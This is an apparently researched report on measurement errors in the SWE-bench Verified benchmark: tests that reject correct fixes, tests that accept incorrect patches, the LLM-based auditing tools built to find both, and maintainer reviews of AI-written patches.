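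The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the corrected benchmark, and each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one leading system. Remembering the fixes could still have helped, since they were public before the models were trained. But remembering a fix is much less of an advantage when the instructions give every model the details the tests require.

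## Automated checks for tests that are too strict

Expert audits take a long time, so several teams have tried using language models to read the tasks instead. Aggarwal and Hu built a tool that looks only for tests that reject correct fixes. They spent $94 on model fees, about seven cents per task, to check all 500 tasks in Verified, the 731 public tasks in Pro and 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified.

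### One question for two judges

The tool uses two language models as judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each judge gets the issue text, the names of the evaluation tests and the pull request's changes to the test files. Neither judge gets the reference fix or the rest of the repository.

The judge has to imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the issue text, but not the tests or the reference fix. It then decides whether, if each of them wrote a correct fix, all of the fixes would pass the evaluation tests.

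Only reasonable fixes count, meaning those that a competent developer could arrive at from the issue text and that work for closely related inputs as well as the reported one. The judge lists everything the tests require, such as function names, values, messages and the order of results. It marks each requirement as stated in the issue text, settled by convention, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would fail or explains why there isn't one. It then scores the tests from 1 to 4 based on the most excessive requirement it found. The examples come from the judges' instructions.

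| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the issue text describes, almost word for word | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3. The test also checks −2.5. |
| 3 | The tests check visible behaviour but accept only one of several valid choices | The issue asks for a clear error when a file format is unknown. The test requires one exact message. |
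| 4 | The tests check how the developers wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a user crashes if the name contains an emoji. The test calls an internal function directly and expects a question mark in place of the emoji. |

A task's final score is the lower of the two judges' scores, so the panel flags a task only if both judges give it a 3 or a 4. Aggarwal and Hu chose this rule to avoid false alarms. In 2024, OpenAI used the highest score instead because it was willing to lose some sound tasks.

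The scale covers wide tests, which check behavior outside the reported problem, as well as overly specific ones. In django-13794, a user reports that the template filter `add` returns nothing when asked to join ordinary text to a "lazy" string, which Django evaluates only when needed. One evaluation test checks whether two lazy integers can be added with a plus sign. A developer who repaired only the filter would fail that test.

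The judge gives a 3 if the tests reject even one reasonable alternative, even if it predicts that most developers would do what the tests demand. OpenAI's annotators could give a 1 to tests that rejected only unusual solutions, and those tasks stayed in Verified. The panel can therefore flag some tasks that the annotators approved, even if both graded correctly.

### Trying the judges on known cases

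To measure how often the panel is wrong, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks for which it was already known whether the tests were too strict. Two groups had overly strict tests: 112 tasks left out of Verified, whose tests all three annotators had expected to reject correct fixes, and 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in their original form, before another project corrected their narrow tests. They treated the tests for 157 tasks from Verified as fair because the annotators had approved them and nearly all the leading AI systems had solved the tasks with differing patches.

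They wrote the judges' instructions using 40% of these tasks and then scored the other 206 once, without further changes. They had decided beforehand that the panel should catch at least 70% of the strict tests and wrongly flag no more than 15% of the fair ones. It caught 100 of 112 strict tests (89%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 fair ones (4%). With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 82% to 94% for strict tests caught and from 2% to 10% for fair tests wrongly flagged.

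On these tasks, requiring both judges to agree gave the same result as using Claude Opus 5.5 alone, which caught 100 strict tests and wrongly flagged four fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol must therefore have flagged every test that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 105 strict tests but wrongly flagged 17 fair ones, and requiring agreement protects against those extra false alarms.

Aggarwal and Hu also tried variations on the first 138 tasks. Running the same instructions again changed the panel's verdict on six of them. Showing the judges the reference fix changed five, which is no more than chance would explain. Seeing the fix did not appear to make the judges more lenient, as hindsight may have done to OpenAI's annotators. With the fix, the panel caught 65 of 75 strict tests instead of 61, and the two judges agreed more often. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced the detailed instructions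 with a single paragraph, the panel still caught 54, so most of its ability to spot strict tests seems to come from the models rather than the instructions.

### The flagged tasks in Verified

The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%), giving 78 of them a score of 3 and the other 39 a score of 4. Aggarwal and Hu compared these flags with the results of the 30 best public submissions to the SWE-bench leaderboard. The submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The panel had flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved.

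One possible explanation is that the flagged tasks are simply harder. The panel did flag long tasks more often:

| Estimated time to fix | Flagged | Submissions that solved flagged tasks | Submissions that solved other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 26 of 194 (13%) | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 65 of 261 (25%) | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 26 of 45 (58%) | 16% | 68% |

But the gap is more than 50 percentage points in every row, so the time estimates can't explain most of it. The flagged tasks could still be harder in some way that these rough estimates don't capture.

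The last row matters because OpenAI originally wanted to find out whether a model could do substantial work without help. If the panel is right, only 19 of the 45 long tasks have fair tests.

### The date that has to be 0-0-0

The task django-16667 shows what the judges look for. Django's `SelectDateWidget` displays a date as three menus, for the year, month and day, but anyone can send the server a request with values that aren't on the menus. If one of the numbers is very large, Python raises an `OverflowError` and the request crashes. The issue describes this crash, and the task is to prevent it.

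The evaluation test calls `value_from_datadict`, the method that combines the three submitted values into one date. For a very large number, the method has to return exactly "0-0-0". The issue text doesn't mention this string or any other return value.

Django already handled impossible dates such as 31 February by returning the values that the visitor submitted. A developer could reasonably treat a huge number the same way. This would stop the crash and keep the widget consistent, but it would fail the test.

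The issue text says that the crash must stop but doesn't specify the return value. At least one reasonable fix would return a different value from the one the test requires, so under the judges' instructions the task deserves at least a 3. All three of OpenAI's annotators had approved the test, although they could have found the problem by searching the issue text for "0-0-0".

The judges can't see the repository, so they don't know how the widget treats other impossible dates. In this task, knowing that would have strengthened the case against the test. In other tasks, the surrounding code might determine a detail that looks unspecified, such as the "invalid int value" message that Django gets from a Python library. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that the missing context could cause both false alarms and missed faults.

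### Loosening the tests and grading again

If a test is too strict, some of the patches it rejected should be correct. Aggarwal and Hu looked for such patches among the 30 submissions, without running any AI system on the tasks again:

1. They collected patches that failed at least one evaluation test but broke no regression tests. This gave them 2,186 patches for 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.
2. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests by removing only the demands that the issue text left open. It got the issue text, the tests, the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but not the rejected patches. It could refuse if it thought the tests were fair.
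3. They checked that at least one loosened test still failed on the unfixed code, that the reference fix passed, and that patches which had solved the original task still solved it.
4. They ran the rejected patches against the loosened tests and counted those that now passed everything.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to loosen the tests for 15 tasks. For the other 93, it produced tests that met all the conditions, typically changing 11 lines. Of the 2,186 rejected patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests, even with every patch for the 15 refused tasks counted as a failure.

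In pylint-4661, a user asks Pylint to stop storing its data in a folder called `.pylint.d` and to follow a common standard, which would put the data in `~/.local/share`. The reference fix puts the data in the cache folder instead, and the evaluation test accepts only that location. None of the 30 submissions passed with this test, but all 30 passed with the loosened one, including a submission that had used `~/.local/share`.

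The difference can also be trivial. In django-11790, the task is to restore a login form's limit on username length. The original test requires Django to store the limit as the number 255. Several systems stored it as the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, which produces the same web page. The loosened test checks the page instead, and 22 of 23 rejected patches passed.

Loosening a fair test will also let more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu needed a comparison. They took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, which had 417 rejected patches in total. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that the tests were fine but to loosen one demand anyway. This time 120 patches (29%) passed.

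Five tasks accounted for 96 of those 120. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches for these tasks and found that, for four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed demand had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of the patches passed.

In another version, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't see the judges' explanations and could refuse to change the tests. It refused for all 79 unflagged tasks. It loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks, and 49% of the patches for the flagged tasks passed. So it could separate the two groups without being told what the judges had found.

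The difference is clearest for tasks that none of the 30 submissions had solved. In the flagged group, 545 of the 745 regraded patches (73%) passed the loosened tests. In the unflagged group, none of the 30 patches passed, even though Claude Opus 5.5 had to loosen something. The unflagged sample is small, but this result is hard to explain if the flagged tasks were only difficult.

### How many points the strict tests cost

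If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a solution, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. The two submissions that tied for first place would rise from 396 to 437 and 434. GPT-5.2, in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, would gain the most, rising from 359 to 419.

The largest of these gains exceeds the smallest by 27 tasks, and only 43 tasks separated first place from thirtieth. As a result, all but two of the submissions would change rank, one of them by ten places. Strict tests therefore affect comparisons between closely matched systems as well as their total scores.

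Aggarwal and Hu describe the gains as an upper bound, mainly because a loosened test can accept a wrong fix. Their checks would catch a test that no longer detects the original fault or that rejects the reference fix, but not one that accepts a partial fix. For example, the loosened pylint test accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its name, so it would pass a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, a location the issue doesn't support.

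The loosening also isn't an independent check on the judges, because Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests and was also one of the judges. In the main run, it read its own explanation and GPT-6.1 Sol's before it edited the tests. If it misunderstood an issue as a judge, it would probably misunderstand it again. Aggarwal and Hu read only a small number of the patches that passed, so nobody has confirmed that most of the 1,331 are correct.

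The comparison with unflagged tasks allows a rough correction. Suppose that loosening the tests on flagged tasks lets through 29% of wrong patches, as it did when the tests were fair. If *c* is the share of rejected patches that are correct, then

*c* + 0.29 × (1 − *c*) = 0.61

This gives *c* = 0.45, at which the average submission would gain about 33 tasks, compared with 44 when every patch counts. Using the 8% from the 74 more typical tasks gives *c* = 0.58, or about 42 tasks. Both figures could be too high, since Claude Opus 5.5 changed about twice as many lines on the flagged tasks and may have removed more requirements that were fair. But larger edits to flagged tasks didn't let more patches through, as 77% passed after the smallest edits and 66% after the largest.

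The upper bound also applies only to the 117 flagged tasks. For another 87 tasks, exactly one judge objected. Aggarwal and Hu used those tasks to develop the instructions for loosening tests and left them out of the results. Some correct fixes probably fail on those tasks too.

The newest systems have less to gain. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks on the Vals AI leaderboard, so it must have passed at least 102 of the 117 that the panel flagged. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models of different ages to supply the missing details from the issue text, with and without the repository, to test whether they recall those details from training or infer them. A model that produces "0-0-0" without access to Django's code was probably trained on the answer.

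### SPICE and ExLabel

Other tools cover more kinds of fault, but they make more mistakes about overly strict tests. SPICE, by Bhatia and colleagues, rates each task's issue text and tests, as OpenAI's annotators did. To rate the tests, it uses the coding assistant Aider, which reads the reference fix, the test files and a summary of the repository. SPICE rates each task three times and takes the majority rating.

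Bhatia and colleagues compared SPICE with the majority verdict of OpenAI's annotators on 110 tasks. With the best model for each rating, SPICE agreed with them on 87.3% of the issue texts and 68.5% of the tests. A tool that approved everything would have done about as well on the texts and only a little worse on the tests, because a majority of the annotators accepted roughly 85% to 89% of the issue texts and 59% to 65% of the tests across all 1,699 tasks. This comparison is approximate, since the 110 tasks had a different mix of projects.

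Members of the team reviewed 48 of SPICE's results and agreed with 93.5% of its ratings for the issue texts but only 60% for the tests. SPICE tended to be too strict, and they recommend that a person check its ratings of tests. In a random half of Verified, SPICE rated the tests inadequate for 52 of 250 tasks (21%). This is close to the panel's 23%, but SPICE's error rate on tests is so high that the two tools may not be flagging the same tasks.

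*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces ExLabel, which learns from earlier ratings. It predicts how the annotators rated a task, compares its prediction with their rating, and writes a short lesson that it can later correct or delete. When it rates a new task, it looks up the three most relevant lessons. One lesson was to avoid tests that require details which could rule out reasonable alternatives.

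This lesson helped with django-15869, whose test requires the exact wording of a deprecation warning. Without the lesson, the same language model treated the test's match with the reference fix as a sign that the test was good. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code searched the repository, found other tests that compared exact warnings, and classified this one as normal. Such tests were normal for Django's developers, but a solver had no way to know the required wording. Access to the repository can therefore mislead an auditor as well as help it.

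The Zhejiang researchers tested ExLabel and SPICE on 165 recent tasks that all three of OpenAI's annotators had rated the same way. Of these, 56 had inadequate tests. The published scores can be converted into counts:

| Language model used by the tool | ExLabel: faulty tests caught | ExLabel: good tests wrongly flagged | SPICE: faulty tests caught | SPICE: good tests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
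| Qwen3.8-27B | 39 of 56 | 7 of 109 | 46 of 56 | 27 of 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42 of 56 | 17 of 109 | 15 of 56 | 9 of 109 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 of 56 | 23 of 109 | 50 of 56 | 26 of 109 |

The paper reports that ExLabel's average score is 24% higher than SPICE's. Most of that gain comes from the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where SPICE missed nearly three quarters of the faulty tests. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two tools performed almost equally well. Both wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the good tests, compared with 4% for Aggarwal and Hu's panel. However, the panel used stronger models on a different set of tasks, and its examples of good tests were easier because leading systems had also solved them. Aggarwal and Hu didn't run SPICE or any other auditor on their tasks.

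### Pull requests that don't match their issues

A fault can also arise when a benchmark pairs an issue with a pull request that does something different. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, read all 500 tasks in Verified by hand and found such a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). A task could have more than one kind:

- In 30 tasks, the reference fix was incomplete or caused new faults, and the developers had to correct it later.
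- In 22 tasks, the pull request did more than the issue asked, often because it closed several issues at once.
- In 18 tasks, people added to or changed the request in the discussion below the issue.
- In three tasks, the pull request finished or repaired earlier work on the same issue.
- In one task, astropy-13033, the tests required an exact error message that the issue text didn't contain.

These 68 tasks don't show how many tests are too strict, because a reference fix that later needed repairs may have fair tests or tests that are too weak. The 22 tasks in which the pull request went beyond the issue come closest to having wide tests, like those in sympy-18199.

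The researchers found surprisingly few tasks with an unstated message, only one. Their definition covers any exact value that the reference fix introduces and the issue text omits, and "0-0-0" in django-16667 seems to fit. They attribute the low number to OpenAI's filtering, because they found the same fault in 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-Gym, which nobody had filtered by hand. The filtering probably helped, but the researchers also seem to have overlooked some cases in Verified.

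Their standard for incomplete issue texts is more objective than OpenAI's. They counted a text as incomplete only if one of the project's maintainers had asked for missing information. If someone who knows the project well can't understand the request, a solver probably can't either. The standard makes judgments easier to repeat, but it misses tasks like scikit-learn-14520 if the maintainers understood the complaint and simply decided what to do about it.

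The 68 tasks were harder for AI systems. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard submissions had solved, 14 had a mismatch. Removing all 68 would raise the average score by 2.77 percentage points, much less than the 7 to 12 points in Aggarwal and Hu's regrading. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the regrading gives credit for doubtful tasks instead of removing them.

The researchers then built PAIChecker to find mismatches automatically. Three language-model agents read the issue, the pull request and related discussions. A fourth looks for contradictions in their findings, and a fifth checks the findings against the code. On 2,438 tasks from SWE-Gym, PAIChecker caught between 63% and 91% of the mismatches, depending on the underlying model. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged between 5% and 15% of the tasks without mismatches.

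PAIChecker and SPICE often disagree, so a task that passes one check can easily fail the other. Of the 644 tasks that both examined, SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. If they had flagged the same numbers at random, the overlap would have been about 62. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools look for different faults, and they give examples where only SPICE was right and others where only PAIChecker was. SPICE's frequent mistakes about tests could also explain some of the difference.

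*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) presents a more general auditor, an agent that has examined 168 benchmarks, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, using the same instructions for all of them. It looks for many kinds of faults, including tests that reject valid alternatives. Each finding includes the evidence and an explanation of why the fault matters.

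### Flagging the right task for the wrong reason

In most of these evaluations, a tool gets credit for flagging a faulty task even if it misidentifies the fault. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tests an auditing agent on faults that benchmark makers have acknowledged and corrected, giving the agent only the original task. The agent correctly identified between 35% and 60% of the faults. Counting every flag on a faulty task would have overstated this rate by up to 54 percentage points.

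The 89% that Aggarwal and Hu report counts flags, so it could be too high for the same reason. Their judges look for only one kind of fault, which makes confusion less likely, but a judge could still object to the wrong line of a test. The regrading is somewhat reassuring. With the judges' explanations, Claude Opus 5.5 made changes that let 61% of the patches pass, compared with 49% without them, so the explanations must often have pointed to demands that were causing patches to fail.

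### Checking tools against doubtful ratings

Most of these tools depend on OpenAI's 2024 ratings, which are in doubt because the annotators often disagreed. Bhatia and colleagues used the annotators' explanations to write SPICE's instructions for judging issue texts, then measured SPICE against the annotators' verdicts. ExLabel learns from the ratings and was tested on them. Of Aggarwal and Hu's 344 known cases, 269 come from tasks that the same annotators rated.

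This becomes a problem if the annotators made the same mistakes, because a tool that repeats those mistakes will seem more accurate than one that avoids them. The Zhejiang researchers reduced this risk for ExLabel by cleaning the ratings first, but the only mistake they looked for in the test ratings was the approval of tests that require an unstated error message.

Aggarwal and Hu's panel flagged four tests in what count as mistakes, because the annotators approved the tests and nearly every leading system passed them. The tests require an exact error message, a particular list order, a particular shape for a numeric array and a particular internal collection. By the panel's definition, these requirements could be real faults, so it is hard to tell whether the panel or the annotators are right.

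Aggarwal and Hu deal with this problem by using only the 112 tasks whose tests all three annotators rejected. If each annotator wrongly objects to about 14% of fair tests, three independent annotators would all object to a fair test only about 0.3% of the time, so these tasks are probably reliable examples of unfair tests.

The examples of fair tests are less certain, because all three annotators may have missed the same fault. Different patches passed these tests, which is good evidence that the tests accept more than one fix. But models that remember a required function name or message from training can use it in patches that otherwise have little in common. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that these results show only that AI systems tend to do what the tests require, and that reasonable alternatives may still exist.

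The 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro come from a separate audit, so they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the 2024 ratings. In the final test, the panel caught 78% of them, compared with 97% of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators had rejected. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the difference to Pro's longer instructions, which state more of what the tests check. The judges may also be better at recognising the kind of fault that OpenAI's annotators noticed.

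The PAIChecker tool was run on 200 open pull requests, and 78 possible mismatches were reported to the projects. Developers replied to 17 of the reports and confirmed 16. This is encouraging, although developers may be more likely to answer a report they agree with.

The Zhejiang researchers tested ExLabel by using it to choose training tasks. A small model solved 66.2% of Verified when trained on the tasks ExLabel kept, and 54.4% when trained on the unfiltered collection. ExLabel therefore seems to select useful tasks, but the result doesn't show that its individual verdicts are right. Both scores also depend on Verified's own doubtful tests.

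### The borderline tasks

Aggarwal and Hu measured the panel's accuracy only on clear cases, so they acknowledge that they don't know how well it handles borderline ones. The known cases include none of the tasks on which OpenAI's annotators disagreed about the tests.

Verified contains more borderline tasks than the set of known cases. The two judges differed by at least two points on 6% of the known cases in the final test and on 11% of the tasks in Verified. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for the known cases and 0.61 for Verified.

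Of the panel's 117 flags in Verified, 111 are on the 343 tasks for which nobody has measured its accuracy. The other six are among the 157 examples of fair tests, which make up the rest of Verified.

If the panel's error rates are the same for these 343 tasks as for the clear cases, about 113 of them have tests that are too strict. If the panel wrongly flags 15% of their fair tests instead of 4%, the estimate falls to about 80. A rate of 15% is possible for these tasks, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% even of the clear cases. The panel could also miss a larger share of the overly strict tests among them, which would raise the estimate. To settle this, experts would have to review a random sample of the 343 tasks without knowing which ones the panel had flagged.

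## Incorrect fixes that pass, and what maintainers say

Weak tests raise a score by accepting fixes that don't work. Annotators using OpenAI's 2024 form could report weak tests as another major problem, but the form had no separate rating for them, so the ratings can't show how common they are.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that it is easier to prove a test too weak than too strict. One wrong patch that passes shows that a test is too weak, whereas a patch that fails may be either wrong or correct but unfairly rejected. Someone still has to establish that the passing patch is wrong, and one way is to read it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early study of 251 patches that GPT-4 wrote for the full SWE-bench, in which 12.75% were incorrect but passed. For Verified, three teams have instead run extra tests on patches that had already passed.

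### Running all of a project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how many incorrect patches this lets through. They collected all 877 passing patches that three AI systems had produced for tasks in Verified, and ran every test file in each project. They counted a patch as incorrect if it failed a test that the reference fix passed. To avoid blaming patches for unreliable tests, they ran each of these tests 20 times with the reference fix. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line.

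Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) were incorrect by this standard, and the three systems' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One patch for django-13279, for example, changed how Django encodes session data. It passed the selected tests but failed one in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoder couldn't read the result.

This is strong evidence, since the projects' own developers wrote the tests. A few of the 68 may still be correct, because an old test can also require an incidental detail.

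### A patch that removes a safety check

Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff, a tool to find mistakes that the developers' tests miss. It selects functions that existing tests call and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model the AI system's patch and the reference fix, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. The tool keeps a test only if it passes with one patch in all 20 runs and fails at least once with the other.

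The task sympy-22714 shows what such a test can reveal. A user who had turned off SymPy's automatic simplification of expressions tried to create the point (1, 2) and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are whole numbers.

SymPy checks each coordinate `a` by computing its imaginary part, `im(a)`. For the number 1, this is normally 0, which Python treats as false, so SymPy raises no error. With simplification off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so SymPy wrongly flags the coordinate as imaginary.

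The reference fix changes the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, so SymPy raises an error only when it can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero. A system called CodeStory instead put the whole check under `if evaluate:`, which skips it whenever simplification is off. Both patches let the user create the point (1, 2), and both pass SWE-bench's tests.

With simplification off, PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with the coordinates `I` (the square root of −1) and 1. SymPy rejects this point with the reference fix but accepts it with CodeStory's patch. The user never mentioned points that really are imaginary, but SymPy rejected them before the patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu reasonably counted the patch as incorrect.

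### When a difference isn't an error

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference fix. A difference doesn't necessarily make a patch wrong, so one of the researchers examined a sample of 77 and discussed the unclear cases with a colleague. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue text didn't specify the details that differed.

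In matplotlib-25311, for instance, a user can't save a figure to a file with Python's `pickle` tool because `pickle` can't store an attribute called `canvas`. CodeStory's patch leaves `canvas` empty after the figure is reloaded, while the reference fix keeps it available. The issue text doesn't specify which behavior is correct. All three of OpenAI's annotators had found the issue texts for these tasks acceptable, so the 51 undecided patches also show that an acceptable text can leave the correct behavior unclear.

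Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are incorrect. They assume that the 260 patches are wrong at a rate of 22 in 77, and add 23 patches that failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference. Those errors would inflate the three systems' scores by about six percentage points. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct, and if they were all incorrect, the share would be about 31%.

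### Adding tests to the benchmark

The other two teams added tests that anyone can use to grade new patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task. They ran these on the reference fix and on patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two researchers with four years of testing experience decided whether the original tests were at fault.

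One example involves a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to points with *x* and *y* values. According to the issue, the function should handle missing data, but the original test covers only data with gaps in both *x* and *y*. One patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only *x* had a gap.

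"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" reported weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. It also found that the grading software, which reads results from a printed log, had misread test names in 271 tasks. In django-13710, for example, the software had recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting this error exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches, bringing the total to 169 after removing duplicates. The first-placed system lost seven solved tasks and tied with the second.

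Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests more aggressively in *SWE-ABS*. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code around the change that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject them. One such patch was for a file reader that should ignore capitalisation. It recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the original tests didn't include.

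The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch in about half the tasks, and the best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

| Method | Accepted patches examined | Judged incorrect | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests | 877 from three systems | 68 (7.8%) | The patch failed a test that the reference fix passed |
| PatchDiff, combined with all developer tests | The same 877 | About 97 (11%), estimated | Researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently |
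| UTBoost | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) | Added tests, with two researchers reviewing differences |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 submissions | 2,184 (19.8%) | Added tests, which the researchers had inspected |

The percentages measure different things. UTBoost's 15.7% applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%.

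### Are the added tests fair?

An added test can be too strict in the same way as an original one, especially if a language model wrote it with access to the reference fix. In pytest-7205, the task is to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displays certain data. The reference fix happens to cut the displayed text off at 42 characters. One test that SWE-ABS added required the text to be at most 42 characters long, although the issue doesn't mention a limit.

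Yu, Cao and colleagues took several precautions against this. GPT-5 reviewed its own tests and loosened those that demanded exact messages or an unnecessary order, or that rejected patches equivalent to the reference fix. Checking against equivalent patches can't catch tests that reject different but reasonable behaviour, because those patches behave exactly like the reference fix. In one example, the "equivalent" patch was the reference fix without a comment.

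The researchers then read the added tests for all 500 tasks, found overly specific ones in 53, and corrected or removed them. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty added tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The share of correct patches rejected is still unknown. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the original total.

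Two of the researchers also studied 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and sorted the rest into smaller groups. They had no category for correct or doubtful patches, so their analysis explains the rejections but doesn't test whether they were right. Wang, Pradel and Liu had been unable to judge two thirds of their sample, so it is surprising that all 100 of these patches were clearly wrong.

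One of the paper's main examples shows why some doubt is justified. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't. SWE-ABS added a test in which the password is a number, and all 25 failed. Environment variables have to be text, so these patches would break if someone wrote a password as a number in their settings. It is debatable whether a fix has to allow for that, since the task as the paper describes it doesn't mention numeric passwords.

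The 11% estimate is therefore better supported than the 20% one, although it comes from only three systems and a sample of 77 patches. The true share could be higher, particularly if many of the undecided patches were wrong.

### Asking the maintainers

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the problem. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers whether they would accept patches that five AI models had written for tasks in Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. It appears from METR's counts that 265 of these patches had passed the tests and that the other 31 served as a separate check.

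The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they were when the issues arose. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written each one. It also asked them to overlook the absence of new tests. For each patch, the maintainers chose whether to merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

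Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with what their project decided years ago. To measure this, METR mixed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, into the patches under review. The maintainers accepted 68% of these fixes. METR therefore divided each model's result by 68%, so if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

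After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than under SWE-bench's tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points, which implies that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing AI patches.

The adjustment is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, maintainers would turn down between about 30% and just over 50% of passing patches. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human fixes, which were already in their projects.

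METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI systems can do. Each system had one attempt, while human developers can normally revise their patches after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and later models may do better.

### Incorrect or unwelcome

The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written. A patch that fails to fix the issue or breaks other code is incorrect, and a better test might have caught the fault. Patches rejected only for poor code work, but are long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. Tests of behaviour wouldn't catch those problems, and the issue text doesn't include style requirements.

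The reasons for rejection matter when comparing models. METR found GPT-5 substantially worse than Anthropic's models at code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many more of the rejected patches had only quality problems, an improvement that a count of merged patches alone would not show.

METR's "roughly half" can't be compared directly with the 11% or the 20%, because it includes working patches that maintainers disliked. But minor complaints about style don't seem to explain the whole gap. METR also asked how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and about 85% of the human fixes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR used that easier standard instead of the merge decision, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

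METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests, partly because OpenAI's annotators had screened out unfair tests. In a separate check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with the audits that found many unfair tests in Verified. However, METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. Maintainers may also have rejected correct patches because of their style.

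### Why the two errors don't cancel out

Since strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, one might hope that the final score is about right. Let *T* be the number of tasks that a system really solves, *R* the number of correct fixes that the tests reject, and *A* the number of incorrect fixes that they accept. The system's result is then

*T* − *R* + *A*

This equals *T* only if *R* and *A* happen to be the same, and nothing in the way SWE-bench was built makes them so.

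GPT-5.2 with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold seems to appear in both sets of regraded results. It originally passed 359 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add 60, and SWE-ABS's stronger tests would remove 75. Taken at face value, these changes lower the total by only 15, to 344, but they change the result on 135 tasks, more than a quarter of the benchmark. The original results on those tasks would mislead anyone trying to learn what kinds of problem the system can solve.

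For other systems, even the total numbers of solved tasks removed and added would differ. On average, the stronger tests removed about 73 solved tasks from each of the 30 submissions they were run on, while the loosened tests added about 44 to each submission in a slightly different top 30. Both figures are probably too high, since some added tests are too strict and some loosened ones too weak.

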